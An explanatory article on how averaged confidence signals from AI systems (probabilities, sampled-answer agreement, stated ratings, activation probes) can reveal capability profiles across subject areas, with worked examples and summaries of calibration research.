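# Using an AI system's confidence to find its strengths and weak areas

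## What confidence is and what it can reveal about a system

An AI system's confidence is a number that estimates how likely the system is to be right or to succeed at a task. An image classifier attaches a probability to each label, a language model can put a percentage next to an answer, and a robot's planning software can compute the odds of reaching a goal. People usually use these numbers for one case at a time, such as when deciding whether to trust an answer or check it. Averaging them over many cases of the same kind also gives a rough picture of what the system does well and where it is weak, often before anyone has marked its answers.

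It is hard to learn a system's strengths and weak areas just by watching it work. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who explains that when we see a person do one thing, we can guess fairly well what else that person can do, but the same guesswork fails with AI systems.

### Four subjects and no marks

Suppose a language model answers 200 questions in each of four subjects and gives its confidence in each answer as a percentage. Nobody has marked the answers yet. The model's average confidence is 91% in biology, 86% in history, 84% in chemistry and 62% in formal logic. These figures are invented but plausible.

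It's reasonable to guess that the model is weakest in logic. Much of the noise in single percentages cancels out over 200 answers, so a drop of more than 20 points probably reflects a real difference in how the model responds to logic questions. The two-point gap between history and chemistry is too small to mean much.

However, the averages don't show the model's actual accuracy, which might be 91% in biology, or 70%. The ranking is still correct if all four averages are too high by the same amount, but it may be wrong if the model is more overconfident in history than in chemistry. The averages also don't show which of the 200 logic answers are wrong, or whether the problem is the model or badly written questions.

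The confidence figures may also reveal less about this particular model than they seem to. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 language models to judge, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six standard test sets. On the factual sets, the models mostly agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model said yes and another said no, the more confident model was barely more likely to do better, after adjusting for differences in overall accuracy. So 62% in logic could mean only that questions like these are hard for language models in general.

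This problem is less serious for someone who wants only a rough picture of one system, because a subject that language models in general do badly on will probably be hard for this one too. It matters more when someone wants to choose between two models, or when a model is unusually good at something and its confidence doesn't reflect that. Moran and Whiting also collected only yes-or-no judgements, so their result applies only partly to percentages given with finished answers.

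### Calibration and discrimination

A *confidence signal* is any number a system produces that should track its chance of being right or succeeding. In the example, it is the percentage. A *region* is a set of inputs or situations that share a describable property, such as a school subject, a type of task or a kind of terrain. A *capability profile* lists regions with an estimate of the system's success rate in each, so the four averages are a first draft of one. A *labelled sample* is a set of cases whose outcomes someone has checked. The example doesn't have one yet.

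A confidence signal can be good in two different ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the observed success rate. If a system is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The table shows three imaginary systems that answer the same ten questions. Each gets the first seven right and the last three wrong, so they differ only in their confidence.

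| Answer | Outcome | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | right | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| 4 | right | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 85% | 40% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 85% | 40% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 85% | 40% |
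| **Mean confidence** | | 70% | 92% | 70% |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.86 |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses System A as an example to define calibration. System A reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding its three mistakes. System B is badly overconfident, but its three mistakes are the answers with the lowest confidence. System C is calibrated, and its confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

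The last three rows of the table are the usual measures.

- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into groups, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. For System B that is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29.
- The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination push it up, which is how A and B come out almost level.
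- *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) takes every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence; *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out the convention that ties earn half credit. System C has 21 such pairs, wins 15 and ties 6, which gives 18/21, or 0.86. Chance is 0.5.

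*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A system could therefore compress all its percentages into the range from 98 to 99, in the same order, and keep the same AUROC. ECE has the opposite weakness. It doesn't measure whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which is why System A can score well on it. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, reports all three measures because of these weaknesses.

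A capability profile mostly needs calibration, and only at the level of whole regions. Suppose a system reported 90% confidence on every biology answer and 60% on every logic answer, and those were its true scores. Its AUROC within each subject would be 0.5, but its profile would be accurate. A system that perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones within each subject could still produce a misleading profile if it was more overconfident in some subjects than in others.

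A system's confidence can be best at separating right answers from wrong ones in the subjects where the system is least accurate. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected answers with confidence percentages from 33 language models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with 250 questions in each of six subject groups. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied and professional subjects, with a mean AUROC of 0.75, and worst in formal reasoning and natural science, at about 0.66 each. The models also scored lowest in the applied group, at 83% on average. They scored highest in the humanities, at 92%, where the AUROC was a middling 0.69.

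Developers seldom publish calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration figures. They call the review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Anyone who wants a profile of a current model will probably have to collect the confidences themselves.

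### Two sources of low confidence

The 62% in logic may mean that the model lacks knowledge or skill, which is a weakness, or that the questions are open or ambiguous, in which case a well-informed expert would hesitate too. Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge *epistemic* and uncertainty from the question itself *aleatoric*. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with "Who won the championship in 2024?", which names no sport, and epistemic uncertainty with a clear question about a niche or recent fact.

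Questions with several correct answers can make a system look weak in an area where it is strong. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model asked to name the active ingredient in Tylenol answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 tries, and a confidence signal based on agreement between tries is 0.9. When asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, the model is again right in 18 of 20 tries, but its answers split between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, and the signal drops to 0.3.

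The same thing happened on their 12,000 factual questions, which had one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48% to 62%, while its agreement-based confidence fell from 51% to 36%. A profile built on that confidence would have wrongly ranked the six-answer questions as a weaker area than the one-answer questions. The confidence the model stated in words barely changed, from 95% to 92%, but was far too high throughout.

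Ambiguity in a question often doesn't lower a model's confidence. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one missing a detail needed to answer it. The five models they tested almost never asked for the missing detail. They picked one reading and answered it, and their confidence on these unanswerable questions tended to be higher than on ordinary questions they got wrong. So an area full of ambiguous questions may look like a strength, which is arguably worse than a false alarm about a weakness.

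Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that current methods can't reliably split a confidence number into epistemic and aleatoric parts to isolate the epistemic one. Rival definitions of the two parts contradict each other even in toy examples, and the paper cites experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. For now, the dependable check is to read about twenty questions from the region, some with low confidence and some with high, and see whether each has one defensible answer.

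### The method in five steps

1. **Obtain a confidence signal for every case.** There are several ways to do it; Kadavath and colleagues, in 2022, had language models judge whether their own answers were true. It pays to look at the raw numbers. For one of Cacioli's models, GPT-oss-120B, the software that extracted the percentages had filled in a default of 50 for 980 of the 1,500 answers. The first version of the paper treated the resulting AUROC of 0.53 as an odd trait of the model. On its 518 genuine responses the figure is 0.80.
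2. **Average the signal within each region.** The choice of regions matters here. Cacioli's six groups looked sensible, but two subjects from the same group were no more alike in how well confidence discriminated than two subjects from different groups.
3. **Compare the regions with each other.** Differences between averages are more trustworthy than the averages themselves, because any overconfidence that all regions share drops out of the comparison.
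4. **Locate the weak regions.** This takes some standard of what counts as good enough. Israelsen and colleagues leave that standard to a human evaluator, which seems right: 62% may be fine for a quiz and hopeless for a tax return.
5. **Check the result against labelled cases.** Someone marks a modest number of answers in each region and compares the scores with the averages.

The fifth step tests the guess about logic. Suppose a teacher marks 50 answers per subject, and the model gets 80% in biology and 50% in logic, against average confidences of 91% and 62%. The model is overconfident by 11 points in biology and 12 in logic, but its lower confidence in logic does reflect lower accuracy. If it had scored 80% in logic too, the difference in confidence would not have reflected a difference in accuracy. Fifty answers give only a rough score, but they are enough to distinguish 50% from 80%.

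### Built profiles and stated profiles

The profile in the example is *built* by averaging many confidences, each about a single case. The system can give these confidences with its answers or in advance. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses a typical in-advance prompt, which shows the model one multiple-choice question and requests its percentage chance of getting it right, but never the answer.

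Another method is to ask the system directly how good it is at a subject such as logic. The answers form a *stated* profile. This takes one question per subject instead of 200, and the system sees no test items. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) uses a method between the two, showing the model a batch of questions and asking how many, from 0 to 10, it can answer correctly.

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LADDER*, collected stated profiles from 18 models on 20 MMLU subjects. For 14 of the 18, the stated profile was closer to the measured accuracies than a flat guess of 50% for every subject. That guess is easy to beat, given that two-thirds of the models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Some models were far off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 93% correctly but underestimated its accuracy by 68 points on average, while Qwen2.5-7B answered 61% correctly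 and overestimated its accuracy by 25 points.

Yin and colleagues separate this overall bias, the *level error*, from the *shape error*, which is the error in the differences between subjects that remains after the bias is removed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a shape error of only 10 points, against 25 for Qwen2.5-7B. This isn't quite enough to show that DeepSeek's model has a good sense of its relative strengths and is only underconfident overall, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little variation between subjects to misjudge. Each session also had 50 questions spread over 20 subjects, two or three per subject, so the measured accuracies were very noisy.

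A separate, more informative test used the models' stated profiles to predict their results on new questions when they could use tools. The profiles were better predictors than a single overall accuracy figure in one of six configurations.

Asking a system to estimate its score after a task, rather than before, may not make the estimate more accurate. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and language models estimated their total scores on tasks such as predicting football games and identifying drawings. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. People typically lowered their estimates afterwards, so someone who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would then estimate about 16. The language models did not make that correction.

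A built profile covers only the questions that went into it, and 200 logic questions from one textbook don't cover all of logic. But each number in it is a response to an actual question, while a stated profile may draw on little more than a general impression that language models are bad at logic. It is therefore reasonable to use the stated profile as a first look and to trust the built one more where they disagree. However, Yin and colleagues scored per-answer confidence separately from the stated profiles, so their main results don't compare the two directly.

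## Ways of obtaining a confidence estimate

Profiling a system's strengths and weak areas requires one confidence number per case. This number can come from the system's output probabilities, agreement between its repeated answers, a rating the model writes, or the network's activations.

| Signal | What it measures | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability, entropy | How a classifier spreads probability over its labels | Output probabilities | None |
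| Token probability | How likely the model was to write the words it wrote | Token probabilities, which some companies withhold | None |
| Agreement | How often repeated answers match | Text only | Often 5 to 20 answers per question |
| Verbalised confidence | The rating or phrase the model writes | Text only | A few words |
| Activation probe | Patterns in the network that go with right answers | The model's weights and a labelled sample | Training a small classifier |

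### Class probabilities and entropy

An image classifier computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest confidence signal is the largest of these probabilities. *Entropy*, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, uses all of them. It is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has an equal share. Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" 70%. If the other 30% all goes to "husky", the entropy is 0.88 bits. If 20% goes to "husky" and 10% to "coyote", the entropy is 1.16 bits, although the top probability hasn't changed.

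Both signals can fail to flag an input that fits none of the classifier's labels. The probabilities have to add up to 1 over those labels, so a photo of a toaster is still classified as a wolf, a husky or a coyote, sometimes with high confidence.

The number of labels also matters when someone compares regions. With four options the top probability can't fall below 25% and entropy can't exceed 2 bits, while with ten options the limits are 10% and 3.3 bits. A ten-option exam can therefore look like a weaker area than a four-option one partly because of its layout. (A robot or game-playing agent has a similar signal in the probability of the action it chooses.)

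### Token probabilities

A language model is also a classifier, whose labels are tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes a new set of probabilities for each token it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that this works well in the right format. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated across the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, when the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the whole option, and when the last option was "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely.

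These models had no chat training. A version trained on human feedback looked badly overconfident, but the researchers largely fixed this by dividing all the logits by 2.5, a number called the *temperature*. For example, logits of 5, 2.5 and 0 give a top probability of 92%, which falls to 67% after the division, while the order of the options stays the same. The same temperature worked on three different tests, which is encouraging for comparisons between regions. However, Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

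In free text, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y^{<t}$ is everything before it. The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Five tokens at 95% each give 77%, and twenty give 36%, so a subject with long answers looks weak. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes this effect. Another option is to use only the probability of the least likely token. Neither method accounts for paraphrases, so a model that is confident that the answer is Washington still has to divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

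### Agreement among repeated answers

A system that gives the same answer every time is more likely to be right than one that keeps changing its answer. One way to estimate confidence is therefore to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its sampling, and calculate the share of answers that match the most common one.

Matching answers by exact wording has the same paraphrase problem. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". The usual remedy is to group answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. Suppose ten samples contain "10 cents" four times, "$0.10" three times and "5 cents" three times. Grouping raises the top answer's share from 40% to 70%. The entropy over the groups, called *semantic entropy*, is 0.88 bits, compared with 1.57 bits over the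 raw strings.

Two long answers to the same question rarely match as a whole, because each contains many claims. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) score each sentence separately. They sample $K$ more responses and have a second language model check whether each one contradicts the sentence. The sentence's confidence score is the share of responses that don't contradict it.

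Agreement among a model's answers is misleadingly high when the model repeats the same mistake. It can also mislead because it drops when a question has several right answers, as in the headache-drug example.

### Confidence in words and digits

The most direct method is to ask the system to state its confidence as a number. This works with any chatbot, but the numbers tend to be coarse. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) cites an earlier result in which GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of the examples across 12 datasets. Average confidence can still differ between subjects, because the share of 0.9s can differ, but the number can't rank two answers that both got 0.9.

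Phrases such as "probably" can also provide a confidence estimate, if someone can turn them into numbers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used psychology research to build a table that gives 115 phrases a numerical value, each based on an average of 336 human ratings. "Toss-up" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. When they applied the table to answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, the resulting scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the scores did worse than chance.

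Duan and colleagues attribute the failures to language models using words differently from people. Models often write "possible" when they are much less uncertain than a person who uses the word. The researchers therefore also fitted a separate table for each model, choosing the values that best explain which of its answers were right. Fitting a table requires a labelled sample, and a single table per model works best if a phrase keeps the same meaning from subject to subject.

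Liu and Cohan found that the same phrase often goes with different levels of agreement between samples on different datasets. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they calculated the average agreement for each phrase, then used these averages to predict the agreement on new sentences. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one, and the error was larger across datasets for all 13 models. The ranking of the phrases by agreement was more stable, but much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

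This drift could distort a profile predictably. In all 13 models, the same phrase tended to go with higher agreement on datasets where the model was more accurate, though the link was very weak for one model. A fixed table would give "probably" the same value in every subject, so it would tend to make easy subjects look harder than they are and hard subjects look easier.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced two signals that later work has repeatedly used. One of them, *P(True)*, is the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct. The prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, then offers "True" and "False" as lettered options. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the letter for "True". This turns any task, including writing code, into the multiple-choice format in which the models were well calibrated.

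Models found it harder to judge their own answers than answers that people had written. With no examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model gives that an answer is true, was mostly close to 50%. Adding twenty solved examples improved its calibration a lot and its discrimination much less. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, although less for code and for maths problems with written-out reasoning.

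*P(IK)*, the probability that "I know", is the model's estimate of whether it can answer a question, made without referring to any particular answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA, then trained the model to predict the share it would get right, using an extra output added to the network. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, even though training had included no such articles.

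The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the 52-billion-parameter model could answer from those it couldn't. LAMBADA is a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The broader training covered every set in the table except GSM8K.

| Test set | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, broader training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 |
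| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration transferred less well than discrimination. On LAMBADA, the version trained only on trivia gave low scores to nearly everything. A capability profile based on those scores would have shown LAMBADA as a weak area however well the model did on it.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) depends on the model or just on the question's difficulty. They trained two models of equal size on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's P(IK) was about 6 points higher on the questions it alone got right. This small difference fits with Moran and Whiting's later finding that models mostly agree about what is hard.

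### Estimates from internal activations

Later researchers have looked for something like P(IK) without retraining the model. As a language model reads text, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and training on labelled answers sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses probes of this form to test whether a model's hidden states mark the correct option before the model writes the letter.

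In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used probes to read a model's hidden state after it had read a question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on trivia predicted whether the answer would be right, and they also worked on other kinds of factual questions. They were more accurate than the models' stated confidence. The models came from three open families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

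This kind of early estimate is less reliable when the model reasons at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B, in its high-reasoning setting, had an AUROC of only 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76, so the model still contained some information that the linear probe couldn't use. But the flexible probe was worse than the linear one at predicting the model's exact success rate.

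Waiting until the model has started reasoning before estimating its confidence may help. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe applied 48 tokens into the reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so that figure is rough.

Liang and colleagues explain why hidden states are a promising source of confidence estimates. The model computes its token probabilities from the hidden state, and the meaning of an answer depends on its tokens, so each step can lose information but can't add any. They illustrate this with a maths question on which a small model's sampled answers all give the same wrong result, while its hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. For an opinion question, by contrast, the token probabilities are spread over many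 phrasings of one view, and grouping answers by meaning is the better choice.

Probes require access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial systems. They also require labelled answers, and a probe trained on one subject may give estimates that are too high or too low on another, as P(IK) did on LAMBADA.

### Comparing one question with another

If a model reports 0.9 confidence in half of its answers, asking it to compare two answers may be easier than asking it to rate each one. Shrivastava and colleagues show a model two questions with its own answers and ask, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" They repeat this with random pairs and combine the results into a score for each question, using methods designed to rank chess players and gamers.

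One of these methods is the Elo rating. Every question starts at 1,000 points. Before each comparison, the current scores $S_w$ and $S_l$ of the eventual winner and loser give the winner's expected chance:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_l - S_w)/K}}$$

The winner gains $K(1-P)$ points and the loser loses the same number, so the scores change more when the result is surprising. For example, suppose $K$ is 100 and the three questions ask for (A) the capital of Australia, (B) the boiling point of ethanol and (C) the solution to a problem in abstract algebra. Suppose also that the model is more confident about A than B, about B than C, and about A than C.

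| Comparison | Winner's expected chance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A over B | 50% | 1,050 | 950 | 1,000 |
| B over C | 24% | 1,050 | 1,026 | 924 |
| A over C | 95% | 1,055 | 1,026 | 919 |

The real procedure goes through the comparisons several times, because the scores after one pass depend on the order of the comparisons. It then rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Rescaling the scores from the single pass above gives 1 for A, 0.79 for B and 0 for C.

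Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 14 multiple-choice datasets. Their main measure is a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. The comparisons scored 3.5 points higher on average than direct ratings, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.1 for Llama 3.1 405B. They scored 1.7 points higher on average than a method that samples several answers and confidences, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse with the comparisons. These results used up to 15 comparisons per question, or about 3,000 extra calls for 200 questions.

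After rescaling, the algebra problem's score of 0 means only that it ranked last of three, and the model might still solve it nine times out of ten. Ranking each subject's questions separately gives every subject scores from 0 to 1, so the differences between subjects mostly disappear. A profile therefore needs pairs that mix subjects, such as a history question against a logic question. Shrivastava and colleagues measured performance within each dataset, so it is unclear how well the method works across subjects.

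### Ratings of effort and ability

It may also be better to ask a model for ratings other than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) took six such ratings from a psychological theory of how people evaluate situations. They had 12 models do 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, maths and translation, and then rate each answer from 1 to 10. Three ratings were about competence (effort, understanding and ability) and three were about feelings and goals, such as pleasantness.

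Ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than confidence did, while ratings of feelings and goals added little. On the standard tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 AUROC points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. These gains are probably too optimistic because the comparison uses whichever rating turned out best for each model, which a user wouldn't know in advance.

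A better reason to use effort ratings is that adding them to confidence usually improved predictions the most. They were also less overoptimistic. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the rating seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

Of the three ratings, effort was usually the best predictor when a task needed several steps of reasoning, while confidence and ability did better on recalling facts. But using effort for maths and ability for history would put the two subjects on different scales. It is safer to collect all three ratings in every subject and compare subjects on one rating at a time.

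### Before or after the answer

P(True) is estimated after the model answers, and P(IK) is estimated before. Estimating confidence in advance takes less computation, and someone can use the estimate before the model answers, for example to send the question to a stronger model. But a finished answer contains evidence that the question lacks, such as a calculation that never reaches a result.

Shrivastava and colleagues measured this difference for GPT-4o by hiding its answers and having it judge which of two questions was harder. The score fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, only about two points below the 84% for the ordinary method, direct ratings made with the answers in view.

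*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap when it compared ways of predicting whether Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could solve a maths problem. The methods were scored from 0 to 1, with equal weight given to problems the model can and can't solve. Without special training, no method that used only the question scored above 0.57. The probability of the least likely token in one answer scored 0.76. Agreement among five answers scored only slightly higher, at 0.78, and took five times the computation.

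Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline hard questions after reflecting on their confidence, effort or ability. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 28% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it was right on 35% of the questions it answered after reflecting on confidence, and 39% after reflecting on effort. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse after reflecting on effort than on confidence, and Gemini 3.0 Flash gained less than a percentage point from any kind of reflection.

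These tests all depend on distinguishing individual questions from one another. A capability profile requires only the right average for each subject, so weak estimates made in advance may still be good enough to build a profile.

### Training a model to judge its own success

Yang and colleagues also trained models to choose, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. To determine the right choice for each problem, the researchers had the original model try it five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one try was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

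The same network solves problems and judges whether it can solve them, so training its judgement can also change its ability. Kadavath and colleagues retrained their whole model for P(IK) without comparing its ability to answer before and after. Yang and colleagues therefore tested each model's problem-solving again after training and scored its judgements against those results.

The damage depended on the training method. Models trained with the simplest method, to output only the correct choice, kept an average of 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science. In one case, the model's judgements increasingly matched its old abilities while its actual ability declined. Models trained to write a reason before the choice kept an average of between 83% and 91% of their original performance.

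Reinforcement learning did not measurably harm the model's performance. The model wrote a reason and a choice, and received +1 if the choice was right and −1 if it was wrong, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Average performance afterwards was 101% of the original in maths and 102% in science. The researchers also checked individual problems, because changes there could cancel out in the average. About 4.5% of problems switched between solvable and unsolvable, less than the 5.4% they expected from the randomness of repeated tries. The judgements also improved, from 0.51 to 0.80 for Qwen3-4B in maths.

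The improvement partly carried over to new subjects. Before training, two Qwen models chose to solve all 722 problems in a coding test themselves. After training on maths or science alone, they delegated 8% to 17% of the problems, and their scores rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6. On a separate set of competition maths problems, the share that Qwen3-4B chose to solve itself fell from 91% at the easiest level to 6% at the hardest.

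Yang and colleagues also compared the coding judgements with the results of an unrelated model. After adjusting for how often that model solved each problem, the judgements still correlated with the trained model's own success rate, at 0.22 to 0.32. With the two models swapped, the correlation was below 0.1. Training can therefore make a model's judgements partly reflect its own abilities, whereas Moran and Whiting found little sign of this in models without such training. However, the correlations are modest, and the largest model Yang and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters.

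### Keeping the measurement the same in every region

Yang and colleagues' labels also show that two subjects can easily end up being measured differently. A maths problem needed one correct try in five, while a science problem needed three. This made sense for their purpose, since multiple-choice answers are easier to guess. But it changes what the share of problems a model chooses to solve means in each subject, so 80% in maths and 70% in science wouldn't show that the model is stronger in maths.

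Comparing confidence across regions requires the same prompt, including the same number of solved examples, because examples changed the calibration of P(True). It also requires the same scale, since a 9 out of 10 for ability, a stated 90% and "very likely" aren't interchangeable. When confidence is measured by agreement between sampled answers, the number of samples, the temperature and the rule for grouping answers also have to match.

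The answer format is harder to keep constant, because some subjects come as multiple-choice questions and others as essays or code. It's best to convert everything to one format where possible. Otherwise, with P(True), the model at least answers the same final question in every subject, although the answers it judges still differ in length and style.

The software that extracts the numbers has to treat every region alike. If it fills in missing values with a default of 50, as happened in the Metacognitive Profile Atlas, and more values are missing in logic than in biology, the missing values alone will make logic look weaker. Dropping them can also mislead, since the model may fail to give a number mainly on the hardest questions. It helps to count the missing values in each region before averaging.

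When two areas have to use different question formats, a small test can show how much the format affects confidence. The evaluator runs 100 questions from one subject in both formats and compares the average confidence. If the averages differ by 8 points, an 8-point gap between a multiple-choice subject and an essay subject may come entirely from the format.

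## Why noisy confidence can still support a coarse estimate

Individual confidences are often far from the truth, but their average over a region can still distinguish strong regions from weak ones. Whether it does depends on the kind of error, because averaging removes some errors, comparing regions removes others, and some remain after both.

### What goes into an average confidence

Suppose someone collects $n$ confidences in region $r$. Their average is roughly a sum of four parts:

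$$\bar{c}(r) = a + b\,A(r) + d(r) + \text{noise}$$

Here $A(r)$ is the region's true accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on each question averaged over all questions in the region. A language model may get the same question right once and wrong the next time, so its accuracy on one question is the chance that a new answer is right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this chance the model's expected accuracy.

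| Part | Meaning | After collecting more cases | After subtracting one region from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Offset common to all regions | Stays | Cancels |
| $b$ | How strongly confidence follows accuracy | Stays | Stays; a small $b$ compresses real differences |
| $d(r)$ | Error peculiar to the region | Stays | Stays |
| Noise | Luck in which questions came up and how the system rated them | Shrinks | Stays |

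A region's own error $d(r)$ is a bigger problem than the common offset. Questions like the headache-drug one have several right answers, which lowers the agreement, so asking 2,000 of them instead of 200 would only measure a misleading number more precisely.

Estimating $a$, $b$ and $d(r)$ requires marked answers as well as confidences. In the opening example, the model's average confidence was 91% in biology and 62% in logic, a gap of 29 points. If the two regions have no errors of their own, the true gap in accuracy is 29 points when $b$ is 1 and 58 points when $b$ is 0.5. It could even be zero, if the model is 29 points more overconfident in biology.

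### Level error and shape error

With marked answers, the total error splits into the level error and the shape error that Yin and colleagues measured for stated profiles. For $R$ regions, the definitions are:

$$\text{level} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \left[\bar{c}(r) - A(r)\right] \qquad \text{shape} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \left|\bar{c}(r) - A(r) - \text{level}\right|$$

The table applies them to the four subjects, with invented true accuracies.

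| Subject | Mean confidence | True accuracy | Error | Error minus level error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 91% | 80% | +11 | −1 |
| History | 86% | 71% | +15 | +3 |
| Chemistry | 84% | 74% | +10 | −2 |
| Logic | 62% | 50% | +12 | 0 |

The level error is 12 points, and the shape error, the average size of the entries in the last column, is 1.5 points. Logic is correctly ranked last by a wide margin. But history and chemistry are in the wrong order, because even a small shape error can reverse a three-point gap in accuracy.

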